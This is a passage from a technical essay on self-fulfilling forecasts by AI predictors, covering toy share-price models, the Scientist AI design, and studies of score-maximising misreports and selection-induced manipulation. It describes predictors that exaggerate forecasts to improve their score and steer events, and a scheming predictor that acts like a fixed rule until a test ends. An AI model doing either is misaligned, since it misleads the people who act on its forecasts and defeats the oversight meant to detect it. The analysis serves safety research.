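The founder's question had only three self-fulfilling answers. Bengio and colleagues describe a simpler case, in which any forecast within a wide range would come true if made. These forecasts are equally accurate, so the selection rule alone determines what happens.

### A price that follows its forecast

A value, such as the total change in a share price in pence, starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 each day. The predictor announces a probability q that the next move will be upwards. Traders act on the forecast, and q becomes the true probability as long as it lies between 1/4 and 3/4. A forecast above 3/4 produces a probability of 3/4, and a forecast below 1/4 produces 1/4. Every number from 1/4 to 3/4 is therefore a fixed point. The clock hand described earlier moved in the same way, but unlike the hand, the price can't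 return to its starting point by continuing in one direction.

Consider three selection rules:

- always announce 1/2
- always announce 3/4
- announce 3/4 when the price is below +20, 1/4 when it is above +20, and 1/2 when it is exactly there

All three are perfectly calibrated. The price rises on three quarters of the days when the predictor announces 3/4, on half when it announces 1/2, and on a quarter when it announces 1/4.

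On a day with forecast q, the price moves by 2q − 1 on average, with a variance of 4q(1 − q). If the forecast is 1/2 every day, the average daily move is 0 and the variance is 1, so after 100 days the average change is 0 and the typical spread (the standard deviation) is 10. If the forecast is 3/4 every day, the average daily move is 0.5 and the variance is 0.75, so after 100 days the price has risen by 50 on average, with a spread of about 8.7.

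The rule with a target takes a little more work. Let s be the share of days that the price spends at +20 in the long run. It must move from +20 to +21 as often as it moves back. It goes up on half of its days at +20 and comes back on three quarters of its days at +21, so it spends two thirds as many days at +21 as at +20. Each position further out gets a third of the days of the one before, because the price moves outwards with probability 1/4 and inwards with probability 3/4. Counting both sides, the shares add up to

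s · (1 + 2 · (2/3) · (1 + 1/3 + 1/9 + ...)) = 3s

They must also add up to 1, so s is one third. The price is within two pence of the target on 25/27 of days, about 93%.

| Rule | Average change after 100 days | Typical spread | Chance of being within 2 of +20 on day 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1/2 | 0 | 10 | 3% |
| Always 3/4 | +50 | 8.7 | 0.1% |
| Hold at +20 | +20 | 1.4 | 96% |

(The last figure is 96% rather than 93% because after an even number of days the price can't be an odd number of pence from where it began.)

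Suppose the price would be equally likely to rise or fall if nobody published a forecast. Then the rule "always 1/2" changes nothing. The rule "always 3/4" steers the price up from any starting point, and the rule with a target steers it to +20 from above or below. The target rule closes the distance by half a penny a day on average, so a price that starts 50 pence away takes about 100 days to get there.

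A predictor needs no memory to follow any of these rules. The question includes today's price, which already reflects all the predictor's earlier forecasts. The Scientist AI Predictor's lack of memory would therefore not prevent this kind of steering.

### The score leaves a tie

A true forecast has an expected Brier loss of 0.25 at 1/2 and 0.1875 at 1/4 or 3/4, the ends of the range. A score-maximising predictor would therefore avoid 1/2. It would also have no reason to exaggerate, as it did with the founder, because a forecast beyond 3/4 no longer makes the price more predictable. Its two best forecasts, 1/4 and 3/4, are both true.

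The score can't break this tie, because a high price is no easier to forecast than a low one. Even a predictor that planned decades ahead to improve its total score would have no more reason to push the price up than a myopic one.

If the predictor breaks the tie with a fair coin every day, the price rises with probability 1/2 overall, so there is no drift, and the spread after 100 days is 10. If it always breaks the tie upwards, the price rises by 50 over the same 100 days. Both rules get the best available score.

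The spread of prices depends on how often the predictor tosses the coin. If it keeps each result for ten days, the spread after 100 days is about 18. If it tosses once at the start and keeps the result, the spread is about 51, because the price ends up near +50 or near −50. A trained network may resemble this last case. Its random starting weights could lead it to break a tie one way, and the finished network would then break it that way every time. Across many training runs the price would have no preferred direction, but developers usually deploy one network, and the price would drift in the direction that network favors.

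A predictor can also keep the price near any target while getting the best possible score every day. The rule in the table loses about 20.8 points per 100 days because it announces 1/2 whenever the price is at +20. If it announced 3/4 there instead, every forecast would be at an end of the range, and the loss would be the minimum of 18.75. The price would then spend a third of its days at +20 and another third at +21, and it would be within two pence of +20 on 93% of days. The same works for a target of −300 or +7.

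### What the mirror rules out

Bengio and colleagues use this walk to show what consequence-invariance requires. Their shuffle is a mirror. It reverses every future coin flip and replaces every announced forecast q with 1 − q, so that each rise becomes a fall. It preserves the prior because, in this example, every forecast is equally likely under the prior. An invariant Predictor must give the same answers in the mirror world, which means that its forecasts at opposite positions must add up to 1:

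Q(up at z) + Q(up at −z) = 1

The rule "always 3/4" fails because the two forecasts add up to 1.5. Holding the price at +20 also fails, because the forecast is 3/4 at both +10 and −10. More generally, a predictor can't satisfy the equation if it pulls the price towards a number other than 0 from both above and below.

Holding the price at 0 does pass this test. The forecast is 3/4 at −10 and 1/4 at +10, which add up to 1. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the mirror doesn't protect a target that it leaves in place. A shuffle must leave the past alone, so the mirror only works around the price at the moment of deployment, which is 0 here. A Predictor could therefore pass the test while holding things as they were on the day the developers released it. That may sound neutral for a share price, but less so for the number of children in a district who can't read.

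The equation also permits the opposite rule, which pushes the price away from 0 by announcing 3/4 when the price is above 0 and 1/4 when it is below. Once the price reached +10, its chance of ever returning to 0 would be (1/3)^10, or about 1 in 59,000. The first few days would usually determine whether it rose or fell for good. A Predictor could also hold the price at +20 if it began to rise and at −20 if it began to fall.

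The full definition requires a Predictor to satisfy other shuffles besides this mirror, and those might exclude more. But invariance constrains the Predictor, while in the Scientist AI design the Scaffold chooses which fixed point to release. The Scaffold can query the Predictor for the probability of a rise if the Scaffold announces 3/4, and if it announces 1/4. The honest answers are 3/4 and 1/4, which satisfy the mirror exactly. If the Scaffold then releases the highest number that would come true, it announces 3/4 every day, and the price climbs by 50 every 100 days even though the Predictor is invariant.

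An auditor could read the Scaffold's rule but would still have to realise that a line of code for breaking ties could move a market. Checking the forecasts' accuracy would not reveal this effect.

### The likeliest story

A programmer might write a rule like "announce the highest", but a predictor could also acquire a consistent rule that nobody wrote. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, describes one way this could happen in the online essay *Self supervised learning and manipulative predictions*. He considers a system trained to fill in missing words. Its developers ask it to complete a sentence naming a promising material for solar cells, then feed it journal articles about whichever material it names. The system is choosing between pyrite and hematite. Articles about pyrite tend to be strange and hard to predict, while those about hematite tend to be clear.

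Byrnes supposes that the system imagines a few stories about what is happening and what comes next, then picks the most coherent one. The story with "hematite" includes sensible articles, so it looks more plausible as a whole. The system answers "hematite" partly because of what that answer will lead to, even though its training rewarded it only for getting the missing word right.

A commenter called interstice objected that this is a mistake in probability. Each particular article about pyrite may be unlikely, but the probabilities of all the articles that could follow the answer "pyrite" add up to 1, so their strangeness shouldn't count against that answer. A system that samples its answers in proportion to their probability would say "pyrite" with the probability it assigned to pyrite being the right word. The commenter added that ordinary language models already work like this. They predict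 each word from the words before it, and training on a confusing article about pyrite adjusts them to predict the article better without making them less likely to say "pyrite".

Byrnes accepted the logic but still expected a capable system to get it wrong sometimes. Suppose it thinks X is likely and Y unlikely, and then learns that X causes Y. It should raise its estimate of Y, but it might lower its estimate of X instead, as people often do. A system would be prone to this if it compared a few complete stories instead of adding up the probabilities of all of them. Another commenter thought a system trained only to predict the next word would gain nothing by looking ahead, but one trained to fill in blanks in the middle of a text might.

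The share price shows how large the difference could be. Suppose the predictor issues one forecast for ten days at a time and looks for the single most likely story of those days. If it announces 1/2, any particular sequence of rises and falls has a chance of about 0.1%. If it announces 3/4, the price has a 5.6% chance of rising every day. A forecast of 1/4 gives ten falls the same chance. The predictor therefore announces one of these two forecasts and the run that goes with it, although that run probably won't happen.

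Any small difference between the two directions will break this tie the same way every time. If traders followed optimistic forecasts up to 0.76 but pessimistic ones only down to 0.25, the story of ten rises would have a chance of 6.4%. A predictor that always told the most likely story would then raise the price by 52 on average every 100 days. With the same one-percentage-point bias in the traders, a predictor that tossed a coin each time between the two ends of the range would raise it by 1 on average.

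Byrnes gives a more general reason why a search for the most likely story might favour certain outcomes. One outcome may be divided among 500 slightly different versions, while another can happen in only one way. Suppose, with invented figures, that a firm has a 60% chance of staying independent, spread evenly over 500 versions, and a 40% chance of accepting its only takeover bid. Each version of independence has a 0.12% chance, so the takeover is by far the most likely single story. If investors make whichever story they hear come true, a predictor that always tells the most likely one causes every such firm to be taken over, while a predictor that samples stories according to their probabilities causes about 40% of them to be taken over.

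Sampling is safer here, but a predictor that learns from the results can still drift towards whichever answer people follow more reliably, as in the earlier toy model.

Byrnes was unsure what such a system would steer towards and said he kept changing his mind. His best guess was inputs the system considered typical, and his second was unambiguous outcomes that come in few versions. The commenter interstice didn't think ordinary training would produce either kind of steering, because training settles in the first self-consistent set of predictions it reaches, even if another set would score better.

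### Habits from data and from tie-breaking

The first fixed point a model reaches can depend on an accident of the data. If the share price rose on 53% of the days in the training records, a model might announce a 0.53 chance of a rise each day. Traders would make that forecast true, so retraining would not change it. The price would then rise by 6 every 100 days on average. Chance alone produces a spread of about 10 over 100 days, so a statistician would need about 1,100 days of prices before the rise was twice the spread due to chance.

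Retraining could also create a habit where there was none. In the founder's case, repeated correction pulled a forecast back to 0.1 or 0.9, but here nothing pulls back a forecast between 1/4 and 3/4. Suppose the developers begin at 1/2 and, after every 100 days, replace the forecast with the share of those days on which the price rose. That share will usually differ from the current forecast by about five percentage points, and the next share will vary around the new forecast. On average, the forecast would take about thirty retrainings to reach one end of the range. By then the price would be drifting in a direction that nobody had chosen and that the original data did not favour.

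A consistent rule can even hold a price in place by accident. A predictor might randomly assign a 1/4 or 3/4 chance of a rise to each price between −20 and +20, and always give the same forecast at the same price. There is a nearly even chance that somewhere in that range, three consecutive prices with a forecast of 3/4 are followed by three higher ones with a forecast of 1/4. These forecasts push the price inwards from both sides. A price in the middle of the six would take 72 days on average to leave them, compared with 12 days if every forecast were 1/2.

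Fornasiere and colleagues suggest breaking ties without regard to consequences, for example by choosing the forecast that commits least about the future. For the share price, this works well if "commits least" means the most uncertain number, because the predictor would always announce 1/2. For Heitzig's founder, the same rule picks 0.8, because it is closer to one half than 0.1 or 0.9. About 800 of a thousand founders would then succeed, twice as many as if the oracle made no forecast, and their success would depend on an answer that any small error would upset.

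The rule "commit least" treats success and failure alike. One thing Heitzig means by an unbiased rule is that relabelling each probability p as 1 − p changes nothing, and "commit least" has this property. In a mirror image of the founder's case, with fixed points at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, it would announce 0.2, and most founders would fail. The rule still moves a thousand founders in one direction, because the investors' reactions aren't symmetric between success and failure.

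### Drift and pursuit

Those who think the danger is overstated can accept all of this and reply that a steady drift in the price doesn't mean the predictor is pursuing a higher price. Fornasiere and colleagues write that a persistent goal in a complex world takes many coordinated choices, each adapted to circumstances. A predictor following the rule "always 3/4" makes one choice and repeats it. Suppose that on day 50 a large investor sells and the price drops by 40. The predictor announces 3/4 on day 51, as it did on day 49. By day 100 the price has risen by 10 on average instead of 50, and the predictor never tries to recover the difference.

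Under the rule with a target, the price does recover. If the same sale takes it from +20 to −20, it returns to the target after about 80 days. This is adaptation, but a thermostat adapts in the same way, and few people worry that a thermostat will resist being unplugged. If traders stopped reading the forecasts, the price would be equally likely to rise or fall, and the predictor would announce 1/2, now the only true answer, and take no other action.

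Developers can stop a drift by changing a line of code, choosing between forecasts with a coin toss, or withholding the forecast. Nothing in the rule would counteract these fixes, though a predictor with the goal of a high price might try to get around them. But a drift can go on for a long time if nobody is looking for it, and the price rises just as far whether or not the predictor has a goal.

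Whether drift counts as a goal also depends on the definition. Fornasiere and colleagues treat goal-directedness as breaking a symmetry. They say that an ordinarily trained classifier has no goal, but that one with double weight on one class has a preference. By that standard, a predictor that always breaks ties upwards looks more like the weighted classifier than the ordinary one. But it doesn't fit their other description of a goal, because its choices are not coordinated or adapted.

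Byrnes instead calls a system a goal-seeking agent if it chooses its output partly for the downstream effects that its own model predicts. By this definition, the rule "always 3/4" isn't an agent, because it ignores the effects of its output. A search for the likeliest story could be one, since it chooses "hematite" because of the articles it predicts will follow, even if the system doesn't want clear articles and would do nothing else to produce them.

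Bengio and colleagues' test for intention, which compares outcomes with what unaimed behaviour would reach, gives odd results after 100 days. A price that moves up or down with equal chances has about a 3 in 10 million chance of rising by 50 or more. Under the rule "always 3/4" this happens 55% of the time, so the test suggests intention even though the rule only repeats one forecast. The rule that holds the price near +20 succeeds 96% of the time, but chance alone would bring the price there 3% of the time, so its success is only weak evidence of intention. Over a few thousand days the test does better on the second rule, because chance would almost never keep the price within two pence of +20 for most of that time. It still suggests intention under the first rule, unless one counts constant forecasts as unaimed behaviour, and then the result depends on what one chooses to call unaimed.

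### An observation that would separate them

The forecasts and the price alone therefore can't distinguish the rules, but experiments could. The table compares two of the rules with a predictor whose goal really is a high price.

| | Someone pushes the price down by 40 | The question asks about a fall instead of a rise | Traders stop reading the price forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announces the highest true number | It carries on, and the price stays 40 lower than it would have been | The price now falls | It announces 1/2, and its other forecasts stay the same |
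| Holds the price at +20 | The price returns to +20 | The price still returns to +20 | It announces 1/2, and its other forecasts stay the same |
| Wants a high price | It carries on pushing upwards | The price still rises | It leans its other forecasts towards answers that raise the price |

Rewording the question can show whether a predictor favors high numbers or a particular outcome. If someone asks whether the price will fall, a predictor that always announces the highest self-fulfilling probability says 3/4, which makes a fall likely. One that wants the price to rise would say 1/4. The founder could run the same check by asking for her chance of failure. A predictor that always announces the highest number would give 90% to whichever outcome she asked about.

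That check can't distinguish a predictor with a goal from one that follows a simple rule about the price itself, such as holding it at +20. Experimenters can distinguish them by blocking the predictor's usual way of influencing the price. Suppose traders also read the predictor's forecasts of the company's sales, and that those forecasts have several fixed points, some better for the share price than others. On a random half of the days, the experimenters hide the price forecast from the traders and tell the predictor they have done so. A predictor following a fixed rule would choose among the sales forecasts in the same way on both kinds of day. A predictor pursuing a high price would choose the more optimistic ones more often when its price forecast was hidden.

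The experimenters would have to compare only sales forecasts that would have come true whether the price forecast was shown or hidden. Hiding the price forecast changes the price, which might affect the company's sales, so an honest predictor's sales forecasts could differ between the two groups for that reason alone. The experimenters would also need to ask many kinds of question, because the predictor might pursue a goal through a kind they hadn't thought to include.

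A shift in the other forecasts would be strong evidence that the predictor is pursuing a goal, while finding no shift would be weaker evidence that it isn't. A predictor that could work around a block might also recognise an experiment, and one with the long-range goals that *Scheming AIs* describes would have a reason to behave like a fixed rule until the experiment ended.

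## Whether trained predictors come to favour some self-fulfilling forecasts

A programmer could write any of the rules that moved the share price, but most predictors get their habits from training. The habit that worries people most is announcing whichever forecast will score best. It is easier to judge whether training produces this habit if we know what such a predictor would announce.

### The best-scoring forecast

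In the founder's case, a score-maximising predictor announces 0 or 1, and both forecasts are false. As Oesterheld and colleagues proved, such a predictor may also misreport when there is only one true answer, and the forecast's influence needn't be strong. In their set-up, the predictor knows the reaction function and the person asking does not. Suppose the reaction function is

g(p) = 0.6 + 0.4 · (p − 0.6)

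The only self-fulfilling forecast is 0.6. Raising the forecast by ten points raises the true probability by four. An honest predictor announces 0.6 and has an expected Brier loss of 0.24. If it announces 0.8 instead, the true probability becomes 0.68 and the expected loss falls to 0.232, the lowest available. A score-maximising predictor therefore overstates the probability by 12 points to reduce its expected loss by 0.008.

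The formula for how the Brier loss changes with the forecast, given earlier, also gives the size of this misreport. At the best forecast between 0 and 1 the rate of change is zero, which rearranges to

p − g(p) = g′(p) · (p − 1/2)

The misreport equals the slope of the reaction function times the forecast's distance from one half, or 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 in this example. It is zero only if the reaction function is flat at the best-scoring forecast or that forecast is exactly one half. A reaction function drawn at random almost never meets either condition exactly, so the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point.

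Oesterheld and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the misreport for a wide class of scores. With the Brier score and two outcomes, the limit is half the steepest slope of the reaction function. If a ten-point change in the forecast never moves the event's probability by more than one point, the predictor gains nothing by misreporting by more than five points. In their simulations with two outcomes, the largest misreports reached the limit for slopes up to 0.5. At steeper slopes they shrank, because the forecast can't go past 0 or 1 and the event's probability follows it more and more closely.

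In Oesterheld and colleagues' simulations with five outcomes, the average misreport was 0.10, but a quarter of the runs were below about 0.04 and a quarter were above about 0.14. Forecasts were on average 0.15 away from the fixed point, the answer that would have been accurate if the predictor had given it. The strength of the forecast's influence explained little of the variation, and the position of the fixed point explained more. The researchers dropped 52 of their 1,000 random cases because the computation took more than two minutes, so the averages may leave out some difficult cases.

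Developers could try a different score. For an event with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues construct scores that make the misreport arbitrarily small, provided the developers know a limit on the reaction function's slope. The stakes in these scores grow exponentially with the announced probability, so a small error lowers the score far more near 2/3 than near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any score with this guarantee must be lopsided in a similar way, and they expect a model trained on one to forecast badly where the stakes are low. Such a score also favours either the highest or the lowest fixed point, depending on how the developers set it up. A predictor trained to maximise a score that favours the highest would announce about 0.9 to every founder. Its forecasts would be nearly honest, but the developers would have unintentionally trained it to announce the highest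 fixed point. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the misreport arbitrarily small for every reaction function with a given limit on its slope.

A score-maximising predictor can do more than choose among self-fulfilling forecasts. It can also influence an event that has only one such forecast, or none. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, gives the example of a hospital that provides extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. Forecasts of 90% and 20% are both false, because the first triggers the care and the second does not. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, the closest to 90% that does not trigger the care, so 90% of these patients die.

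Unlike choosing among fixed points, misreporting leaves a gap between forecasts and outcomes. In the example with a slope of 0.4, events with a forecast of 80% happen 68% of the time, and after about sixty such forecasts the gap would be twice as large as the typical variation due to chance. An overconfident predictor would show the same kind of gap, though, and training alone can cause overconfidence. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that models that train on outcomes for long enough may drift towards forecasts of 0% or 100%. Every recorded outcome is a yes or no, and a model that sees the same questions often enough can learn the answers. Auditors could separate the two causes by including events that no forecast can influence, such as the weather, because an overconfident model would exaggerate those forecasts too, while a score-maximising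 one would not.

### Four ways a model might learn to do this

Ordinary training leaves out the influence term that rewards exaggeration. Hudson lists four ways a trained model could still come to exploit its influence.

A model might search over forecasts by predicting what each would bring about and announcing the one with the best expected score. Developers could build in such a search, or a model could learn it as a useful general skill. A language model that reasons in writing could do it in plain words. The model must prefer the forecasts that score better, not just look for one that will still be true once people have heard it, as Maxwell's stock analyst did.

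Selection can also come from outside gradient descent. Developers may keep whichever models do best after release, as in the example of the two shops, or customers may make the selection instead. If a firm's forecasts come true partly because people act on them, customers who choose the firm for its track record reward its influence as well as its skill.

Hudson's third route is generalisation from historical data to a setting where forecasts affect the outcome. On questions about the past, a model that reports its estimate and a model that aims for the best score give the same answers, so training can't favour one over the other. They differ only after release, when their forecasts can affect the outcome and one announces 0.6 and the other 0.8. This can happen without any mistake by the developers, and they couldn't detect it from the training record.

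The last route is to build models without gradients. Hudson gives no example, but one would be a method that altered models at random and kept whichever scored best in live use. It would compare models on outcomes that each had helped to cause, and Christiano said ordinary training never makes that comparison.

Hudson also showed that a model can learn to manipulate when training rewards it. In a small simulation, a model forecast the results of eight possible actions, and a simulated person chose among them. The model learned to steer the person towards actions with predictable results. It became better at forecasting whichever action the person chose, but worse at forecasting all eight, and the person's gains levelled off earlier and lower than with other training methods. However, Hudson deliberately included the influence term in training by making the software calculate how each forecast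 would change the person's choice. Removing the term from a model that already manipulated reduced the manipulation. This supports the claim that the influence term matters, but it doesn't show whether any of the four routes would introduce the term without someone deliberately adding it.

### Selection among learners in 2020

The best direct evidence on selection comes from the 2020 paper *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built two very simple tests of whether a learner will accept a lower score now to make its later tasks easier.

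In one test, a learner guesses two random numbers at each step, both of which average zero. Guessing zero for both is best on any single step. But if the learner guesses above 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero on the next step, which makes it easy to guess. Guessing above 0.5 resembles the oracle's choice of a slightly worse forecast on Monday to make Tuesday's delivery more predictable.

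The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent plays each round against its own previous move:

| | After it defected last time | After it cooperated last time |
|---|---|---|
| Defects now | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| Cooperates now | −1 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 1/2 to the present reward and subtracts 1 from the next. The experimenters trained their agents to maximise only the present reward, and such an agent should always defect.

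Learners that used ordinary methods almost always behaved as intended. The experimenters then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth, and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. The scoring formula stayed the same. But with large populations and short intervals between replacements, the learners often failed both tests, guessing above 0.5 for the second number and cooperating with their future selves.

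The agents cooperated partly because selection was based on results over a longer period than each learner optimised for. But they also cooperated when selection took place after every step. A habitual defector usually earns −1/2, because it also defected last time, while a habitual cooperator usually earns 0. Selection therefore removes habitual defectors, even though defecting always earns more on the current step. No agent had to plan, and each agent's policy was a single adjustable number.

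Cooperation also emerged without selection. Krueger and his co-authors tried Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a running average of the reward that followed each of its moves. They set the agent to ignore future rewards, but in 10 of 30 runs it ended up cooperating most of the time. When such an agent switched to defecting, its first defection earned 1/2 and the next few earned −1/2 each, so the average for defection was soon no higher than the average for cooperation, and the agent switched back. Without a particular starting point, the agents always learned to defect. Averaging past rewards led these agents to the same cooperation that the copies reach by reasoning that they will choose alike.

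As a remedy, the experimenters moved the learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's sacrifice benefited another. This brought failures in both tests close to the level of ordinary training, although the agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time with ten learners and selection at every step. The remedy worked in every Q-learning run.

The remedy failed in a more realistic simulation. A small network recommended news articles to ten types of user, predicting which article each would click. Showing people an article increased their interest in its topic and changed how often they came back. Population-based training made the network's predictions more accurate, but users' interests drifted faster and further, and the audience narrowed more quickly, usually to a single type of user. The experimenters stress that they built the drift into the simulation, and that they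 found population-based training increased it.

These experiments make it credible that selection could lead predictors to favour some self-fulfilling forecasts, as Hudson suggests, because a change that looked like routine tuning was enough to reveal the incentive. However, they used very small learners in environments designed to elicit this behaviour, and there seems to be no published replication with a modern language model.

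### Language models that train on outcomes

Developers now train language models on forecasting questions with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever it did before a good reward. The reward is usually a proper score based on the real outcome. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* describes a 14-billion-parameter model whose Brier score improved from 0.214 to 0.197 with this training, about the same as the score of OpenAI's o1.

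*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) defines proper scores as ones that reward true beliefs, but does not add the condition that the forecast must not affect the event. Training data have usually met that condition. *AlphaBet* (2026) rewards its forecasting agents with a negative Brier score, and *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares logarithmic, Brier and spherical rewards. Both use questions that have already resolved. Neither this training nor training on the replayed questions in *Forecast-Dojo* could have rewarded forecasts for influencing events.

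Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came closer to the dangerous case in *FutureWorld*. They say earlier work with rewards based on outcomes used only questions that had already been resolved, whereas their system asks about the next day. Each evening it collects up to 500 questions from public websites, and the model searches the web and gives its probabilities. The following evening, the system looks up the answers and trains the model on them. It discards questions whose answers aren't available yet, about 36% over five days. Three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters became generally more accurate and better calibrated over eight days.

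The outcomes were still open when these models made their forecasts, but that alone doesn't create an incentive to influence them. Han and colleagues describe storing the forecasts until the answers arrived, and don't describe publishing them. If no one read the forecasts, they couldn't affect the outcomes, so the reaction function was flat. Even with readers, forecasts couldn't have changed some of the outcomes, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas would fall between 84 and 85 degrees.

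Suppose a developer took the further step of announcing the forecasts. What the model learned would depend on how the developer assigned the rewards. Han and colleagues sample four forecasts for each question and train with a method called GRPO, which strengthens the forecasts that score better than the others in their group. If the model gave four forecasts for founders like Heitzig's, the developer could announce each to a different founder or announce only one of them, say 0.9, and score all four on the same result:

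| Forecast | Expected loss if each goes to a different founder | Expected loss if one founder hears only 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

With four founders, training strengthens 0 and 1, the two false forecasts that make a founder most predictable. With one founder, it strengthens 0.9, which is true. When all four forecasts are scored against the same probability, the part of the Brier loss that measures the event's uncertainty is the same for each and cancels out, so making the event easier to predict gives a forecast no advantage. Announcing a forecast could still give it an advantage by moving the probability away from the other three, so sharing one result doesn't remove every incentive.

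Reinforcement learning on published forecasts can provide the comparison between self-fulfilling forecasts that ordinary training lacks, as long as each forecast has its own audience and its own outcome. A system that advised many similar customers and learned from how each case turned out would meet this condition more easily than one that forecast elections.

Other proposed rewards would be easier to influence than events are. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* suggests using later prediction market prices as a training signal when an event hasn't resolved. A forecast can't change prices that were already recorded. But if traders read the model's forecasts, they could move a price to match a forecast within hours, even if the forecast had no effect on the event. The same proposal allows training a model on its own later forecasts, which use newer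 information. The model's first forecast could then be rewarded as accurate merely because the model repeated it, even if nobody else read it.

### A test on current models

None of these forecasting studies set out to test whether a model had come to favour some self-fulfilling answers, and there seems to be no published test of this on current language models. In their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) say that future work needs, among other things, ways to handle the feedback between released forecasts and outcomes.

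Such a test would need an audience whose reactions the experimenters could measure. Paid participants, or other language models, could play investors who hear a forecast and decide whether to fund a startup in a game. By announcing many different numbers, the experimenters could learn the reaction function of each game. They would then train copies of one language model in four ways:

- on finished games, in which no investor heard its forecasts
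- on live games, with all its sampled forecasts scored on the result of the one announced
- on live games, with each sampled forecast going to its own investors
- on finished games, after which the experimenters keep the copies that score best in live play

Afterwards, each copy would forecast new games, knowing who the investors were and that they would hear the answer. Some games would have the reaction function with a single fixed point at 0.6 and a slope of 0.4. A model that reports its estimate would announce 0.6, and one that maximises its score would announce 0.8. If Christiano is right, the models trained only on finished games should announce about 0.6. If they announced about 0.8 without ever having been rewarded for influencing investors, that would be evidence for Hudson's route through generalisation. The models with separate audiences are the most likely to exaggerate, so if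 even they didn't, there would be much less reason to worry about trained predictors.

Other games would have stable fixed points near 0.3 and 0.8. A score-maximising model should favour 0.8, which makes the result more certain. In the mirror image of those games, with fixed points near 0.2 and 0.7, it should favour 0.2. A model that simply tends to give high numbers would choose the upper point in both. The experimenters would need to repeat each kind of training perhaps twenty times from different random starts, because a single model might lean one way by chance. If most models trained on live games leaned towards the more certain result, and those trained on finished games didn't, the difference would have come from the training.

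They could also link the games, so that a slightly worse forecast in one made the investors easier to predict in the next. This would be a language-model version of the 2020 tests, and the copies chosen for their live scores would need the closest attention. It would be worth including models of several sizes, because a reassuring result from a small model might not hold for a larger one. In the news simulation, selection increased the drift among learners that were more than 60% accurate and reduced it among less accurate ones.

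## The middle view that the forecast may influence events but the predictor should not choose

Nobody yet knows whether training gives predictors a preference among self-fulfilling forecasts, but the answer would matter less if a predictor never got to choose among them. Some researchers therefore accept that forecasts will influence events and worry instead about the predictor's freedom to pick one of several answers that would each come true. Heitzig points out that people consult an oracle because they want its answer to affect what they do, so he tries to remove the oracle's choice among answers while still letting its answer influence people.

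### Code that people can read makes the choice

Bengio and colleagues move the choice of forecast from the Predictor to the Scaffold, which must follow explicit criteria that people have audited. Acceptable criteria include scores on fixed data, results on standard tests, the gap between a forecast probability and the probability it would produce, and the Predictor's own estimates of harm.

Most of these criteria don't help with Heitzig's founder, whose self-fulfilling answers are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. The gap is zero for all three numbers, and scores on old data measure the Predictor, not the numbers, so only harm is left to choose by. If people have told the system to avoid a wave of business failures, the Scaffold announces 0.9. But if the founder sells cheap machines for making DNA, and people have told the system to avoid an engineered pandemic, her success would make a pandemic slightly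 more likely. The Scaffold therefore announces 0.1 to her and to every similar company, and nine in ten of them fail. That might be a good policy, but a government that wanted it would normally have to argue for it in public.

A rule of always choosing the announcement with the lower estimated harm also makes tiny differences decisive. If the Predictor puts the risk of a pandemic at 0.00010 after one announcement and 0.00011 after another, the difference may be an error, which would then determine whether the company survives. Auditors could require a minimum difference, but they would need another rule for smaller differences.

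When a question has no self-fulfilling answer, Bengio and colleagues suggest releasing the forecast that is roughly closest to the probability it brings about. In Hudson's hospital, a forecast risk of death above 70% triggers extra care, which cuts a patient's risk from 90% to 20%. A forecast of 70% misses by 20 points, and any higher forecast misses by at least 50. The Scaffold would therefore announce 70%, as a score-maximising predictor would, and 90% of these patients would die. If the hospital gives no extra care without a forecast, the Guardrail wouldn't block this, because it compares each release with releasing no forecast. Announcing 71% would save most of the patients, but the Scaffold would have to put avoiding harm ahead of telling the truth.

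In this design, something still chooses among forecasts, and a system that prefers the less harmful one has a goal. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this. They describe the Guardrail as deliberately sensitive to consequences, and they accept that the whole system may be an agent even if the Predictor is not. But people wrote the goal down, others can read and change it, and the Scaffold pursues it only by choosing what to release.

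People also have to define the harm. Bengio and colleagues leave the definition open and remark that one able to withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They think an imperfect definition is good enough here because it affects only the Guardrail and their analysis. That is plausible when the Scaffold chooses among three numbers, since a flawed definition can do only so much damage with three options. It is less plausible for a 300-word reply, which could take an enormous number of forms. A search through those for the least harmful reply would tend to find ones whose harm the definition missed. Hudson and Treutlein's objection to choosing whichever forecast is best for people therefore gets stronger as the number of candidates grows.

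### An answer that leaves nothing to choose

Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities, which a fixed rule determines completely. The rule uses the founder's chance of success after she and her investors hear any given set C, written f(C). For a single number, f is the ordinary reaction function g. For the empty set, which stands for an oracle that declines to answer, f is 0.4. For a set with several numbers, Heitzig assumes that people react to its midpoint m and its width w, and that a wide range unsettles them and pulls the result back towards 0.4:

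f(C) = (1 − 0.6w) · g(m) + 0.6w · 0.4

Requiring only that f(C) lie in C would still leave the oracle a choice. The sets {0.1} and {0.9} both meet this requirement and have nothing in common, so there is no single smallest set to report. The range from 0 to 1 always meets it but gives no information. The requirement also doesn't account for readers who act on only part of the answer. An investor who hears "between 0.1 and 0.4" may settle on 0.4, and the answer should remain correct if everyone does the same.

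Heitzig therefore requires the set to contain exactly the probabilities that could result if people adopted some part of it and acted on that part. For any set C, let F(C) be the set of values that f takes on the subsets of C, including the empty set and C itself. The oracle needs a set for which F(C) = C, and it can build one by starting with the empty set and applying F repeatedly.

| Set so far | Results of its subsets |
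|---|---|
| nothing | 0.40 |
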